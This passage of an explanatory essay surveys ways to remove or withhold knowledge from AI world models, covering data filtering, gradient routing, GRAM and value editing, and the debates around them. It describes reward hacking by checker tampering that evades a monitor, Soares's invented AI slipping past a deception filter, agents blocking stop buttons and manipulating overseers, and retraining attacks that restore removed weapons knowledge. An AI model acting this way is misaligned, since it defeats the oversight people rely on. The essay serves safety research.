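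They also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. One hybrid reached its goal in 90% of runs in a maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall, compared with 100% and about 90% for the two original models. Another hybrid, whose first half came from a weaker planner, reached the goal in 72% of maze runs but never succeeded with the wall. So capable world models can share a good deal of structure. But two networks can resemble each other without using human concepts or storing any concept in one place.

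### When a concept has several copies

A commenter on Ruthenis's 2023 proposal objected that a world model can divide the same world in several ways, so several of its internal concepts may roughly match one human concept. In a similar example from Ruthenis, a learner can group people by country, industry or political movement. All three groupings are useful, but nobody could recover the concept of a mathematician from the grouping by country.

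Suppose an editor has a 90% chance of finding each copy of a concept, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 59% for five copies and 12% for twenty. A missed copy matters especially when a planner uses the model, because the planner will use that copy whenever the highest-scoring plan depends on it. Someone who asks the model a few questions may never come across it.

### A world model with no agent attached

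In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes to build a readable world model from scratch, without an agent. People would search it for knowledge that could reduce the danger from AI, such as how to enhance human intelligence or how to align an AGI.

The method is compression. The shortest exact description of a large and varied dataset would store each regularity once and refer back to it wherever it recurs, so an editor would have only one copy to delete. The shortest description might be in a code that nobody can read, however, so Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. The compression program could still define a better language, but the definition would count towards the total length. A neural network would be a long definition, because the description would have to list every parameter separately. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest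 definitions to build on one another in small, readable steps. A reader could trace any term back to plain Python and then work forwards.

The result would still be hard to read, and Ruthenis compares the task to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. One commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still find their way around it. According to Ruthenis, earlier attempts at readable AI failed because they searched directly through symbolic structures, which is a slow way to learn. The new agenda requires only the output to be symbolic.

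Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems.

| Subproblem | Task | Status in September 2025, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Find the high-level concept behind low-level data, such as the cell behind its molecules | Well-developed theory; looks highly tractable |
| "Truesight" | Recognise a known concept in new data, as when a newspaper's front page covers a different event each day | Solid understanding, but no formal version |
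| Dataset assembly | Cut raw data into samples that share one structure | Preliminary ideas only |

The first two depend on each other. The program needs many examples to learn a concept, but it has to have already learned the concept to recognise the examples. Dataset assembly, the least developed of the three, would have to resolve this circular dependence.

Ruthenis published four more detailed posts in the days after the agenda appeared. The project remains theoretical. Ruthenis has since estimated about a 50% chance of having the necessary theory by the end of 2027, and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. On the project's funding page, *Synthesizing Standalone World Models*, the funder Thomas Larsen explains a $40,000 grant by saying the agenda is unlikely to work but would matter a great deal if it did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended another $50,000.

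Ruthenis calls the intended model "inert", meaning it has no goals or policy. One commenter doubted that anyone could build a good model this way, because there are endless things to learn, even about wrinkles in shirts, and only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one thing over another. Ruthenis would have people make these choices by selecting the dataset and deciding what to ask. Another commenter warned that an accurate model of the world contains models of agents, and that a simulated agent might try to influence the people running the simulation. Ruthenis suggested leaving agents out of the data, since physics and biology might be enough for medical research. The commenter replied that agents have shaped almost everything people observe, so removing them could make the model unreliable.

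An inert model also stays inert only until someone connects a planner to it. When a commenter raised this risk, Ruthenis proposed sharing the sensitive algorithms only with trusted people. Readability would still help if someone connected a planner, because the designers could delete whatever they did not want the planner to use before it was connected.

### Giving the planner only what a task needs

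Johannes Mayer, another AI safety researcher, wants people to design the learning and planning algorithms rather than produce them through training. In *Goal*, Mayer proposes keeping these algorithms fixed, so that only the world model changes as the system learns. The system would work on one narrow task, such as uploading a human mind to a computer. Mayer accepts that the world model would by default be too large to read. But designers could impose general rules on its structure, much as programmers avoid certain commands to keep their code easy to follow.

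Designers who knew how the model stores concepts could also write a procedure that finds the smallest set of concepts needed for a given task. The planner would receive only that set. Mayer expects that for very many tasks the set would not include human manipulation, so the planner could not use that concept even if it remained elsewhere in the model.

Mayer does not give an algorithm, but one possible version picks the smallest set of concepts C for which V(C), the score of the best plan that uses only those concepts, is at least some target τ. Suppose a planner designing a bridge can score 90 with engineering concepts alone, and 97 if it can also use knowledge of how to pressure the city council into a larger budget. The procedure withholds the knowledge about the council if τ is 90, but includes it if τ is 95. The method therefore protects people only if the designers will accept a plan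 that is good enough instead of the best one. Steven Byrnes replied to Mayer that manipulating people is useful for many tasks, so he would expect the better plans to need it.

### Deleting a concept and withholding it

Mayer's procedure withholds a concept for one task but leaves it in the stored model, whereas deletion removes it for every task. Deletion still protects people if someone steals the model or connects a different planner. But it also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users and from any system that monitors the agent. Withholding could let one stored model supply virology to a vaccine laboratory and leave it out for a travel agent, but the procedure then has to choose correctly what to withhold for every task.

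In both cases, as with the warehouse robot, the designers also have to choose a replacement prediction. Suppose a manager approves a doubtful request with probability 0.8 when tired and 0.2 when rested, and is tired a third of the time. If the designers hide tiredness and use the average, the model predicts approval with probability 0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔ = 0.4 at any hour, and the planner gains nothing by waiting. But the model may also contain the time of day, and the manager may usually be tired in the evening. If the designers average separately for each hour, the model predicts more approvals in the evening and the planner sends its request then, so they also have to hide the connection between the hour and the approvals.

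## Keeping the knowledge out during training

Ruthenis and Mayer would both take a concept away from a planner after the world model has learned it. Advocates of data filtering think the most reliable approach is to keep the model from learning the material at all, because then nobody has to find it in the network or check for other copies. Recent experiments mostly concern knowledge of weapons, but an earlier version of the idea concerned knowledge of people.

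### Training without data about people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to work on AGI systems that contain no model of human psychology. Many safety proposals depend on such a model, because the system has to learn what people want or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that the model makes the system's work hard to check. In their example, a system designs a city's transport network and people inspect the design before building it. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows nothing about people, but a system that can predict its inspectors may have found a design that only looks good to them.

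Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is good, and that inspectors approve 95% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68. If the system predicts the inspectors well enough to get 60% of its bad designs approved, that probability falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.54) = 0.15.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. A system that predicts people accurately needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them, so a bug could do more damage than in a system that models only puzzles. If a planning agent's world model contained no knowledge of people, deception would lose its advantage. The model couldn't predict that a misleading message would win a manager's approval, so the planner would have no basis for preferring that message.

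Proponents of training a system without information about people accept that it would be hard to use. Even describing a task such as designing a transport network reveals something about the people it serves, and puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. They suggest training in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Another proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it considers nothing else. STEM AI might help with protein folding, but it couldn't help to align other AI systems with human wishes. It might also build a second system without the same restriction. Another objection is that people who watch and correct an agent's reasoning give it information about themselves, so designers would have to give up some oversight to keep it ignorant of people.

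These arguments are not backed by experiments. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and researchers who filter that text have chosen narrower subjects to remove.

### Filtering out weapons data

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of language models from scratch at Anthropic. One model in each pair learned from ordinary data and the other from filtered data. To filter the data, the researchers used a small language model to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then removed those that scored above a threshold. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents.

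On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics. But the unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, and most of that knowledge remained after filtering. The result is better evidence that filtering preserves other abilities than that it makes a model safer. The researchers did not test whether further training or a helpful prompt would bring the knowledge back.

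They also found it hard to judge which classifier to use. They compared six methods on artificial documents, and the best was a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real documents, the trained model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filtering. The artificial documents may have been too unlike the real ones.

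The larger study is *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Its language models have 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers tried to remove biology related to biological weapons. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used a second classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage.

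A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and made a second version of the test that doesn't show the model the choices. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their general abilities.

They then ran a *relearning test*, which trains a model on related data to see whether the missing knowledge returns quickly. The test used 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject over 10,000 training steps, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after they were trained. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but did not give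 the filtered models any knowledge of the subject.

EleutherAI concedes that 300 million tokens is not a lot. An attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands more, but good data may be harder to get, since the training texts and test questions that the researchers borrowed reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering may also work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from language models by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to harmless knowledge. In their largest models, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

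### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A second defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal processing of harmful text, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model on the subject and supplied the abstract.

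WebDreamer's world model reads the current web page before predicting what an action will do, so a web agent with a filtered model could look up the missing virology and plan with it. A commenter in the forum discussion of work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (described later in this section) argues that filtering would still help, because a developer who runs the model on its own servers can watch for dangerous material in the prompt, and because a model that first has to read millions of tokens of virology needs more computing power than one that learned it in training.

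EleutherAI also tried something close to Holtman's deliberately false model. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology texts with false information, subtly in one version and blatantly in another, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the removed subject. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. They also think the errors never formed a consistent false picture because Claude rewrote each document separately. The result is discouraging for designers who want a planner to believe something specific and false.

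Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were not reliably safer. EleutherAI's explanation is that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. On that account, filtering suits virology but probably not knowledge of how people respond to pressure or flattery, which a model can pick up from almost any novel, email or argument.

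An agent's own controls pose a different problem, because the training data come from the agent's experience. The designers of the warehouse robot could delete from its record every day on which staff pressed the stop button. Its model would then predict that nobody ever presses the button. The robot would leave the button alone but, as in the earlier example, would not prepare for a stop. The designers would also have to keep filtering for as long as the robot learns.

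### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering is also a costly way to serve different users, because a vaccine laboratory that needs virology and a travel agent that doesn't would need two separately trained models. It also depends on good labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when EleutherAI's classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

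Developers can instead let the model learn the material, but only in weights that they can delete. A language model learns by predicting the next token, measuring its error and computing a *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Normally every weight changes. In gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024), developers block some of these adjustments to control which data change which part of the network.

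Shilov and colleagues reserved some of the neurons and attention heads (the components that relate one token to another) in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, letting biology articles change only the reserved weights, and then set those weights to zero. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary one. Filtered models needed 85 to 92 million, and a model that had undergone *unlearning*, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, needed 13 million. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

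### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the method to several subjects at once. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developers add a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive category. All the extra neurons for one category form its *module*.
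2. On general text, the general weights learn in the usual way. Now and then a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the general weights learn to work with or without it.
3. On flagged text, such as a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the error, and the general weights stay frozen for part of the time.
4. After training, the developers delete the modules that a given user should not have.

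With four categories, the output of a layer is

G(h) + m₁V(h) + m₂C(h) + m₃N(h) + m₄L(h)

where h is the layer's input, G is the general part, and the other terms are the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. Each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it isn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run. The researchers never switched on all four modules together during training, yet the model knew as much virology with all four as with the virology module alone.

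In the main experiment on the four categories, the general weights still learned from half of the flagged batches, although Anthropic's summary for general readers describes them as frozen on flagged text. Freezing them on more batches isolates the knowledge better but also deprives them of useful material. The researchers measured this trade-off on a model trained on children's stories.

The *compute ratio* compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A ratio of 0.7 on a topic means the model predicts that topic as well as the ordinary model did after 70% of its training. When the general weights never learned from flagged stories, the ratio was 0.69 on deleted topics and 0.90 on general stories. When those weights always learned from flagged stories, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97.

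### How well the deletion holds

The stories model has 26 million parameters and was trained on two million stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The researchers updated the general weights on 30% of the flagged batches. They compared GRAM with filtering and with an unlearning method that pushes a trained model towards maximum uncertainty on the unwanted topics. To test relearning, they trained each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each deleted topic.

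| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is almost indistinguishable from filtering here, and retraining nearly cancels the unlearning. But a ratio of 0.78 is high for topics the filtered model never saw. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other stories, and no method that spares those other stories can remove that knowledge.

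The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each sensitive category. GRAM again matched filtering before and after retraining, while a short retraining mostly reversed the unlearning. This retraining attack was small, using about half a million tokens per category. EleutherAI's attack used about 600 times as much text, though on a larger model. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models.

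They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models without the virology module fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size, and retraining closed less of the gap. This is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. In their post on the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. For someone worried about weapons, that absolute level of ability matters more than the gap with an ordinary model.

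GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. The researchers hid half the labels and trained the filtered model on all unlabelled text as if it were general text, so it learned from the unlabelled sensitive documents. Its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. In GRAM, all the modules stayed active on unlabelled text, and the ratio after deletion was 0.60. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from further virology papers, labelled or not. The researchers hid labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss one kind of document repeatedly. They list that case as an open question.

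A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train on filtered data and then add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. This did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, but the adapters interfered with one another when combined, and, like filtering, the method had trouble with missing labels.

The most basic limit of all these methods is that some sensitive knowledge overlaps so much with useful knowledge that it may be impossible to separate the two. A virology module can hold knowledge found only in virology papers, but the general weights still learn cell biology, statistics and laboratory practice from the rest of the training data. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

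Roland and colleagues also didn't test whether later training the model to follow instructions would spread the knowledge again. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method first moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts and then trains the whole model further. The router keeps sending hazardous text to the same experts, so most of what the model learns from that text ends up there, and the developers remove those experts before release. World models that keep learning while an agent acts would need a similar method.

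### A removable module in a planning agent

GRAM is the closest existing method to editing a world model between learning and planning. Designers could train a world model with its modules in place, delete one from a copy, and let the planner search only that copy. This looks easiest to try on a language model that simulates websites or software for a separate agent, such as Qwen-AgentWorld, because GRAM already works on that kind of network. But if the agent's policy has already practised with the module in place, deleting the module comes too late, as with Dreamer's actor.

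The designers would have to choose the categories and label the data before training, so they couldn't respond to a danger they noticed only afterwards. They also couldn't choose what the model predicts after they remove a module. Holtman replaces the effect of the stop button with a definite rule, but here the general weights would produce the prediction. The robot's model might predict that jamming the button does nothing, or that it doubles the day's reward. Roland and colleagues measured average error on text, but a planner looks for the plans with the highest predicted reward, so it could select plans whose reward the model overestimates.

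The closest test on an agent-like system concerns behaviour instead of knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the program that checks it, so it could cheat by tampering with the checker. A monitor detected only the crudest kind of tampering. When the researchers penalised the tampering that the monitor detected, the model switched to a kind that the monitor missed, and cheated in about 26% of its attempts.

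The researchers' own method leaves the reward unchanged and lets attempts flagged by the monitor change only a removable set of weights. During training, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted those weights, it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before the training. This suggests that designers could clean up a policy as well as a world model. But the model in this experiment acts without searching. An agent that also had an accurate world model could find the same trick again by planning, even after its policy had lost the habit of cheating.

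## The case for changing what the planner wants

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AGI that learns similarly to the human brain, would change an agent's goal and leave its world model accurate. Byrnes expects such an AGI to use a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, and in *Foom & Doom 2* compares its safety problems to MuZero's rather than to those of language models. Nobody can experiment on such a system yet, so this debate rests on arguments and thought experiments.

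### Byrnes's objections to Mayer

Mayer expects that a planner given only the concepts its task needs could usually complete the task without manipulating people. Byrnes disagreed in the discussion of *Goal*, using the example of designing a better solar cell. The design requires experiments, which require money and equipment, and people decide who gets them. The best plan therefore involves manipulating people, so a procedure that looks for the concepts behind the best plan would give the planner the concept of manipulation.

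How far this holds depends on what the planner controls. If it only picks materials and layers, and a physics simulation scores the design, no message to a funder can raise the score. If it runs the whole research programme, it could send such messages. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), is happy for ruthless planners to play chess or design chips. But Mayer's example of a narrow task is uploading a human mind, which probably requires a long research programme.

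Byrnes also doubts that a general learning algorithm would leave people out of its world model. If it can learn about cars by looking at a street, it will learn about people too, and if it can work out how an engine runs, it can work out human psychology. Even if designers gave the model a hand-built module for people and withheld that module, the rest of the model would still have to learn from unlabelled data and could learn about people from it.

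To delete what the algorithm learned about people, an editor first has to find it. Byrnes argued to Mayer that programmers would never finish if they had to write facts such as "tires are black" by hand. But if the system learns them, the result is a vast table of entries in which one numbered entity implies another with probability 0.36, and nobody knows which entity is a tire. Mayer answered that even such a table would be progress, because researchers don't understand the internal structures of current networks. He added that it is easier to prove things about program code than about a neural network.

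Byrnes thinks the improvement would be too small to matter. An image classifier written as a program of 5 million lines, with a million meaningless variable names, would be a little easier to understand than one with 100 million weights, but neither would be readable. People already understand the algorithms that train neural networks, and only the learned contents are obscure. When Mayer said that every approach to AGI has this problem, Byrnes took that as a reason to solve it before building any AGI.

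Byrnes argued that a tidy format would not solve the problem either, because the difference between advising and manipulating someone does not depend on how a model stores its concepts. Mayer offered the smallest-set procedure as a counterexample and suggested that designers could also limit how many steps ahead the planner searches. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how deep a search has to go before it finds dangerous plans, and that these may be simpler than the intended ones.

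They also worry about different failures. Mayer wants to stop the world model from simulating a dangerous person or agent so accurately that the simulation tries to escape. Byrnes considers this unlikely, and expects a failure in which the model, planner and value function all work as designed, but the system wipes out humanity because it gives a high value to something it shouldn't. If the values were right, knowledge of manipulation would do no harm, because the planner would not pursue the things manipulation could achieve.

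This argument applies better to knowledge of people and of the agent's controls than to knowledge of weapons. A planner with good values might refuse to help a malicious user, but someone who steals the system can give it new values, and the world model will still contain knowledge of virology.

### Raising the value of a concept

During the exchange, Byrnes pointed Mayer to a proposal that edits an agent's *value function* and leaves its knowledge unchanged. The value function is the learned part of the agent that scores an imagined situation or plan by how well it is expected to turn out. Dreamer's critic is a value function.

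Byrnes illustrates the edit with a person whose greatest hero says the moon is wonderful. The person learns nothing new about the moon, but if the remark makes a deep enough impression, every thought involving the moon becomes more attractive. They may collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and fiercely oppose a villain who wants to blow up the moon.

The change spreads because thoughts are made of concepts. In Byrnes's simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

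V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the value of a concept, and each w is the concept's share of the thought. Suppose the moon has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. If the thought of a moon poster on a wall is 40% about the moon, that thought scores 4. Designers don't have to foresee which plans will involve the moon, because each new plan gets its score from the concepts in it.

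For an AGI, Byrnes uses the concept of human flourishing. The agent first learns about the world, including human language. The designers then record which parts of its network are active when, for example, a character in a video says the words "human flourishing", and give that activity a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero.

Byrnes does not know whether this would lead to a good future, and admits several weaknesses:

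- The activity might represent someone saying "human flourishing" in a video, rather than flourishing itself. Researchers would have to study when it occurs and what it connects to.
- An agent that gives no value to anything else might not bother to recharge its battery. Designers would have to let useful steps acquire some value, and the agent might then pursue those steps at the expense of flourishing.
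- Flourishing is a loose bundle of associations. These may come apart as the agent learns more and considers unfamiliar plans, and the designers don't control which of them it keeps.
- The edit has to come after the agent has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist.

"Being helpful and accepting correction" would also be hard to use as the concept. Designers would need examples of the agent being sincerely helpful to find the concept, but an agent that is only pretending behaves the same way.

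A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that a long planning search can find plans that score highly for obedience without being obedient, by exploiting errors in the world model or value function. The commenter added that an agent needs protection against such errors to work at all, so developers may have to solve part of this problem anyway.

Byrnes's plan also depends on finding a concept in an unlabelled model, which Byrnes doubts Mayer can do. Deleting a concept requires finding every copy, whereas raising its value could start with one good copy. But if the editor picks the wrong concept, raising its value gives a capable agent the wrong goal, while deleting it mostly removes some of the agent's ability.

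### A plan that no detector recognises

Some developers hope to get an honest AI by penalising deceptive thoughts during training. Nate Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in *Deep Deceptiveness* why this might fail. In Soares's invented story, an AI designs an artificial bacterium and sends lists of experiments to a laboratory that people run. Its training has left it with a mechanism that cuts off any thought leading towards deception. It evades its overseers anyway:

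1. The laboratory responds slowly to long lists, because operators inspect them and often throw them away. The developers have kept the discarded lists out of the AI's memory, following older research on how to stop an AI from learning to avoid interruptions. The AI therefore knows only that delays grow faster than the length of the list. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
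2. It looks for the cause and finds that the delays depend partly on the operators. The mechanism then cuts off its reasoning, because thoughts about operators checking its work could lead to deception.
3. A process that monitors the AI's reasoning detects the stall and tries a method that has solved other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract graph, a network of points and weighted links. Some points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully they check.
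4. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so short lists first.

The mechanism does not react because it has never had to work on graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. When the AI translates the solution back into laboratory terms, it finds that it had all the necessary knowledge and that only certain thoughts had failed to run, so it begins to investigate why.

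Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI reasoning to look stranger. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why the AI wouldn't find a more mundane way around the block. If it did, that would strengthen Soares's general point that deceiving the operators helps the AI reach its goals, and that an AI with many general-purpose methods has many ways to discover this.

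Soares sees two ways to prevent an AI from being deceptive. Developers could give it goals that deception really would not advance, so that it could consider deception freely and decide against it. Or they could make sure that it never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the benefit of deception, which would require a far better understanding of its workings than penalising bad behaviour does.

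### Whether this tells against deleting knowledge

The argument rests on four premises, and the rival proposals attack different ones.

| Premise | What it concerns | Who tries to make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's methods work across many subjects | Capability | Nobody, because the AI would lose much of its use |
| Its model contains the facts behind the plan | Capability | Those who delete or filter knowledge |
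| It wants to finish the task and has no wish to be honest | Goal | Byrnes |
| Evading the operators serves its goals | Goal and world | Soares, in reality; Holtman, in the planning world |

Byrnes replied to Soares that the AI in the story applies its intelligence to its experiments but not to being honest, which it does only by reflex. If it also strongly wanted to be honest, it would search its own plans for hidden deception and be glad to find it. A critic in the forum discussion answered that this desire is much harder to instil than a desire to build something, because deception covers a huge range of actions with unclear boundaries. An AI with only trained reflexes might treat those reflexes as obstacles. Byrnes agreed that punishment is a poor way to teach honesty, partly because it also teaches the AI not to get caught.

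The premise about knowledge matters more for editing. Soares's AI can draw its graph only because its model still contains what it knows about the operators, so the story is most directly an objection to penalising thoughts. The warehouse robot shows why the kind of edit matters. With an accurate model, it expects 8 points from moving boxes all day and 9 if it first spends an hour jamming the stop button. A penalty of 2 on thoughts of jamming lowers that plan's score to 7. But if the robot could instead spend the first hour blocking the button with a forklift, that plan would still score 9. It would also score 9 if the designers falsified only the prediction that jamming works. If they delete the effect of pressing the button, as Holtman does, moving boxes all day scores 10, and neither way of blocking the button scores more than 9.

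Two details of the story count against deletion. First, the AI might have worked out the right weekday and the trick with the short lists from the pattern of delays alone, without a concept of operators. A planner with no concept of tiredness could likewise learn to send its requests in the evening. Second, the AI predicted a 200-year delay only because its developers had removed the discarded lists from its memory. Its best explanation of the remaining data was false and gave it a reason to avoid inspection.

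Deceptive behaviour can also arise in a system that has no knowledge to delete. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to detect, they sped up at random, so some passed by luck. He succeeded by eliminating fast reproducers in the main environment as well. The post concludes that deception can be a property of the situation rather than of anyone's thoughts, and recommends giving AI systems goals that include not deceiving people.

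Ofria's organisms did not plan, and selection kept whatever escaped the test. Editing a world model does not protect against that process. A policy that also learns from real rewards can acquire manipulative habits that the agent's model predicts are useless. Dreamer's actor is less exposed to this risk because it trains only inside the model.

### Screening policies in a mapped model

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that planning and reinforcement learning produce ruthless behaviour by default, because these algorithms search for whatever maximises the objective. An AI meant to make someone happy may drug them, and one given a rule against lying learns only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks language models have mostly avoided this by imitating people, though a commenter noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. Byrnes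 also says nobody yet knows how to make a powerful planner reliably kind, so changing the goal is an unsolved problem too.

In the discussion of that post, Valentin Forch suggested using the world model without deleting anything from it. After training, designers could discard the part of the agent that acts and search the world model with standard planning algorithms that people understand. They could also test an untrusted policy by running it inside the model, and throw it away if the rollouts showed it harming far more people than ordinary human behaviour does, or if it fell for a trap.

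Such a test needs an accurate model. If designers had deleted manipulation from the model, it would predict that manipulative messages have no effect, and a manipulative policy would pass. They would therefore have to screen policies with the original model and plan with the edited copy. Byrnes also expects a smart AI to recognise when it is being tested, so traps may fail.

The designers would also have to understand what the rollouts show. Byrnes asked Forch to imagine a model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. One connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but the model would store only two node numbers and a strength of 0.16209. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes, and Byrnes asked how anyone could tell whether it kills 200 million people. Forch replied that far fewer than a hundred high-level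 states would be active at once, and that researchers could identify them because they stay the same when the input changes slightly. Forch thinks interpreting these states would be easier than interpreting today's language models. Neither offered experimental evidence.

Even a complete map would need constant revision if the agent kept learning. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and changes their own world model about five times a second, and expects an AGI working at human speed to do the same. At that rate, it would make 432,000 changes a day, and checking them at one minute each would take 300 days of uninterrupted work. A company that stopped to check would lose to a competitor running 100,000 copies at full speed.

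Forch would audit the policy once, however long that takes, and then let it run at full speed. This is reasonable if the world model no longer changes, but if the model keeps learning and the policy depends on it, the agent gradually becomes different from the one that passed the audit. Forch's main example is self-driving, where a model that predicts reliably for 30 seconds would already be very useful, and developers could freeze it and repeat the audit with each update. Byrnes is concerned with agents that found companies or develop new sciences over many years without supervision, and does not think a frozen model could do that work.

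## Whether the model can be kept separate from the planner

Holtman's false model, a deleted GRAM module and Forch's audit all treat the world model as a separate part of the agent that designers can change but the rest of the agent does not. Diagrams of agents usually show it that way, but Holtman warns alongside one such diagram that many popular designs merge or approximate the parts to speed up computation or save memory.

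### Whether learning cancels the edit

A commenter in the forum discussion of Holtman's proposal to regulators objected that if one reinforcement learner contains both the learned model and its edited copy, the learned model will compensate for the copy's distortion.

To see what compensation would involve, suppose an office agent earns 10 points when a manager approves its request. A misleading message gets approval with probability 0.5, so it is worth 5 points on average, while an honest message is worth 2. With an accurate model, the planner sends the misleading message. The designers then subtract 0.4 from the model's estimate of that probability, leaving 0.1. The planner now calculates that the misleading message is worth 1 point, so it sends the honest one.

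Suppose the learning system adjusts the world model to raise the points that the agent actually earns. If the model outputs 0.9 instead of 0.5, the edit turns this into 0.5, the planner goes back to misleading the manager, and the average score rises from 2 to 5. Any output above 0.6 would have the same effect on this one choice. Over many choices with different alternatives, an output of 0.9 earns the agent the most points, because the edit turns it into the true value.

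A learner that only has to predict gains nothing by outputting 0.9 instead of 0.5, because its average squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.41. This holds only if the designers measure the error before the edit. If they measure it afterwards, 0.5 gives an error of 0.41 and 0.9 gives 0.25, so ordinary training on predictions also leads to 0.9.

| What the learner has to improve | Edit | Best output | Probability the planner uses |
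|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions before the edit | Subtract 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Predictions or rewards after the edit | Subtract 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Predictions or rewards after the edit | Replace with 0.1 | No output helps | 0.1 |

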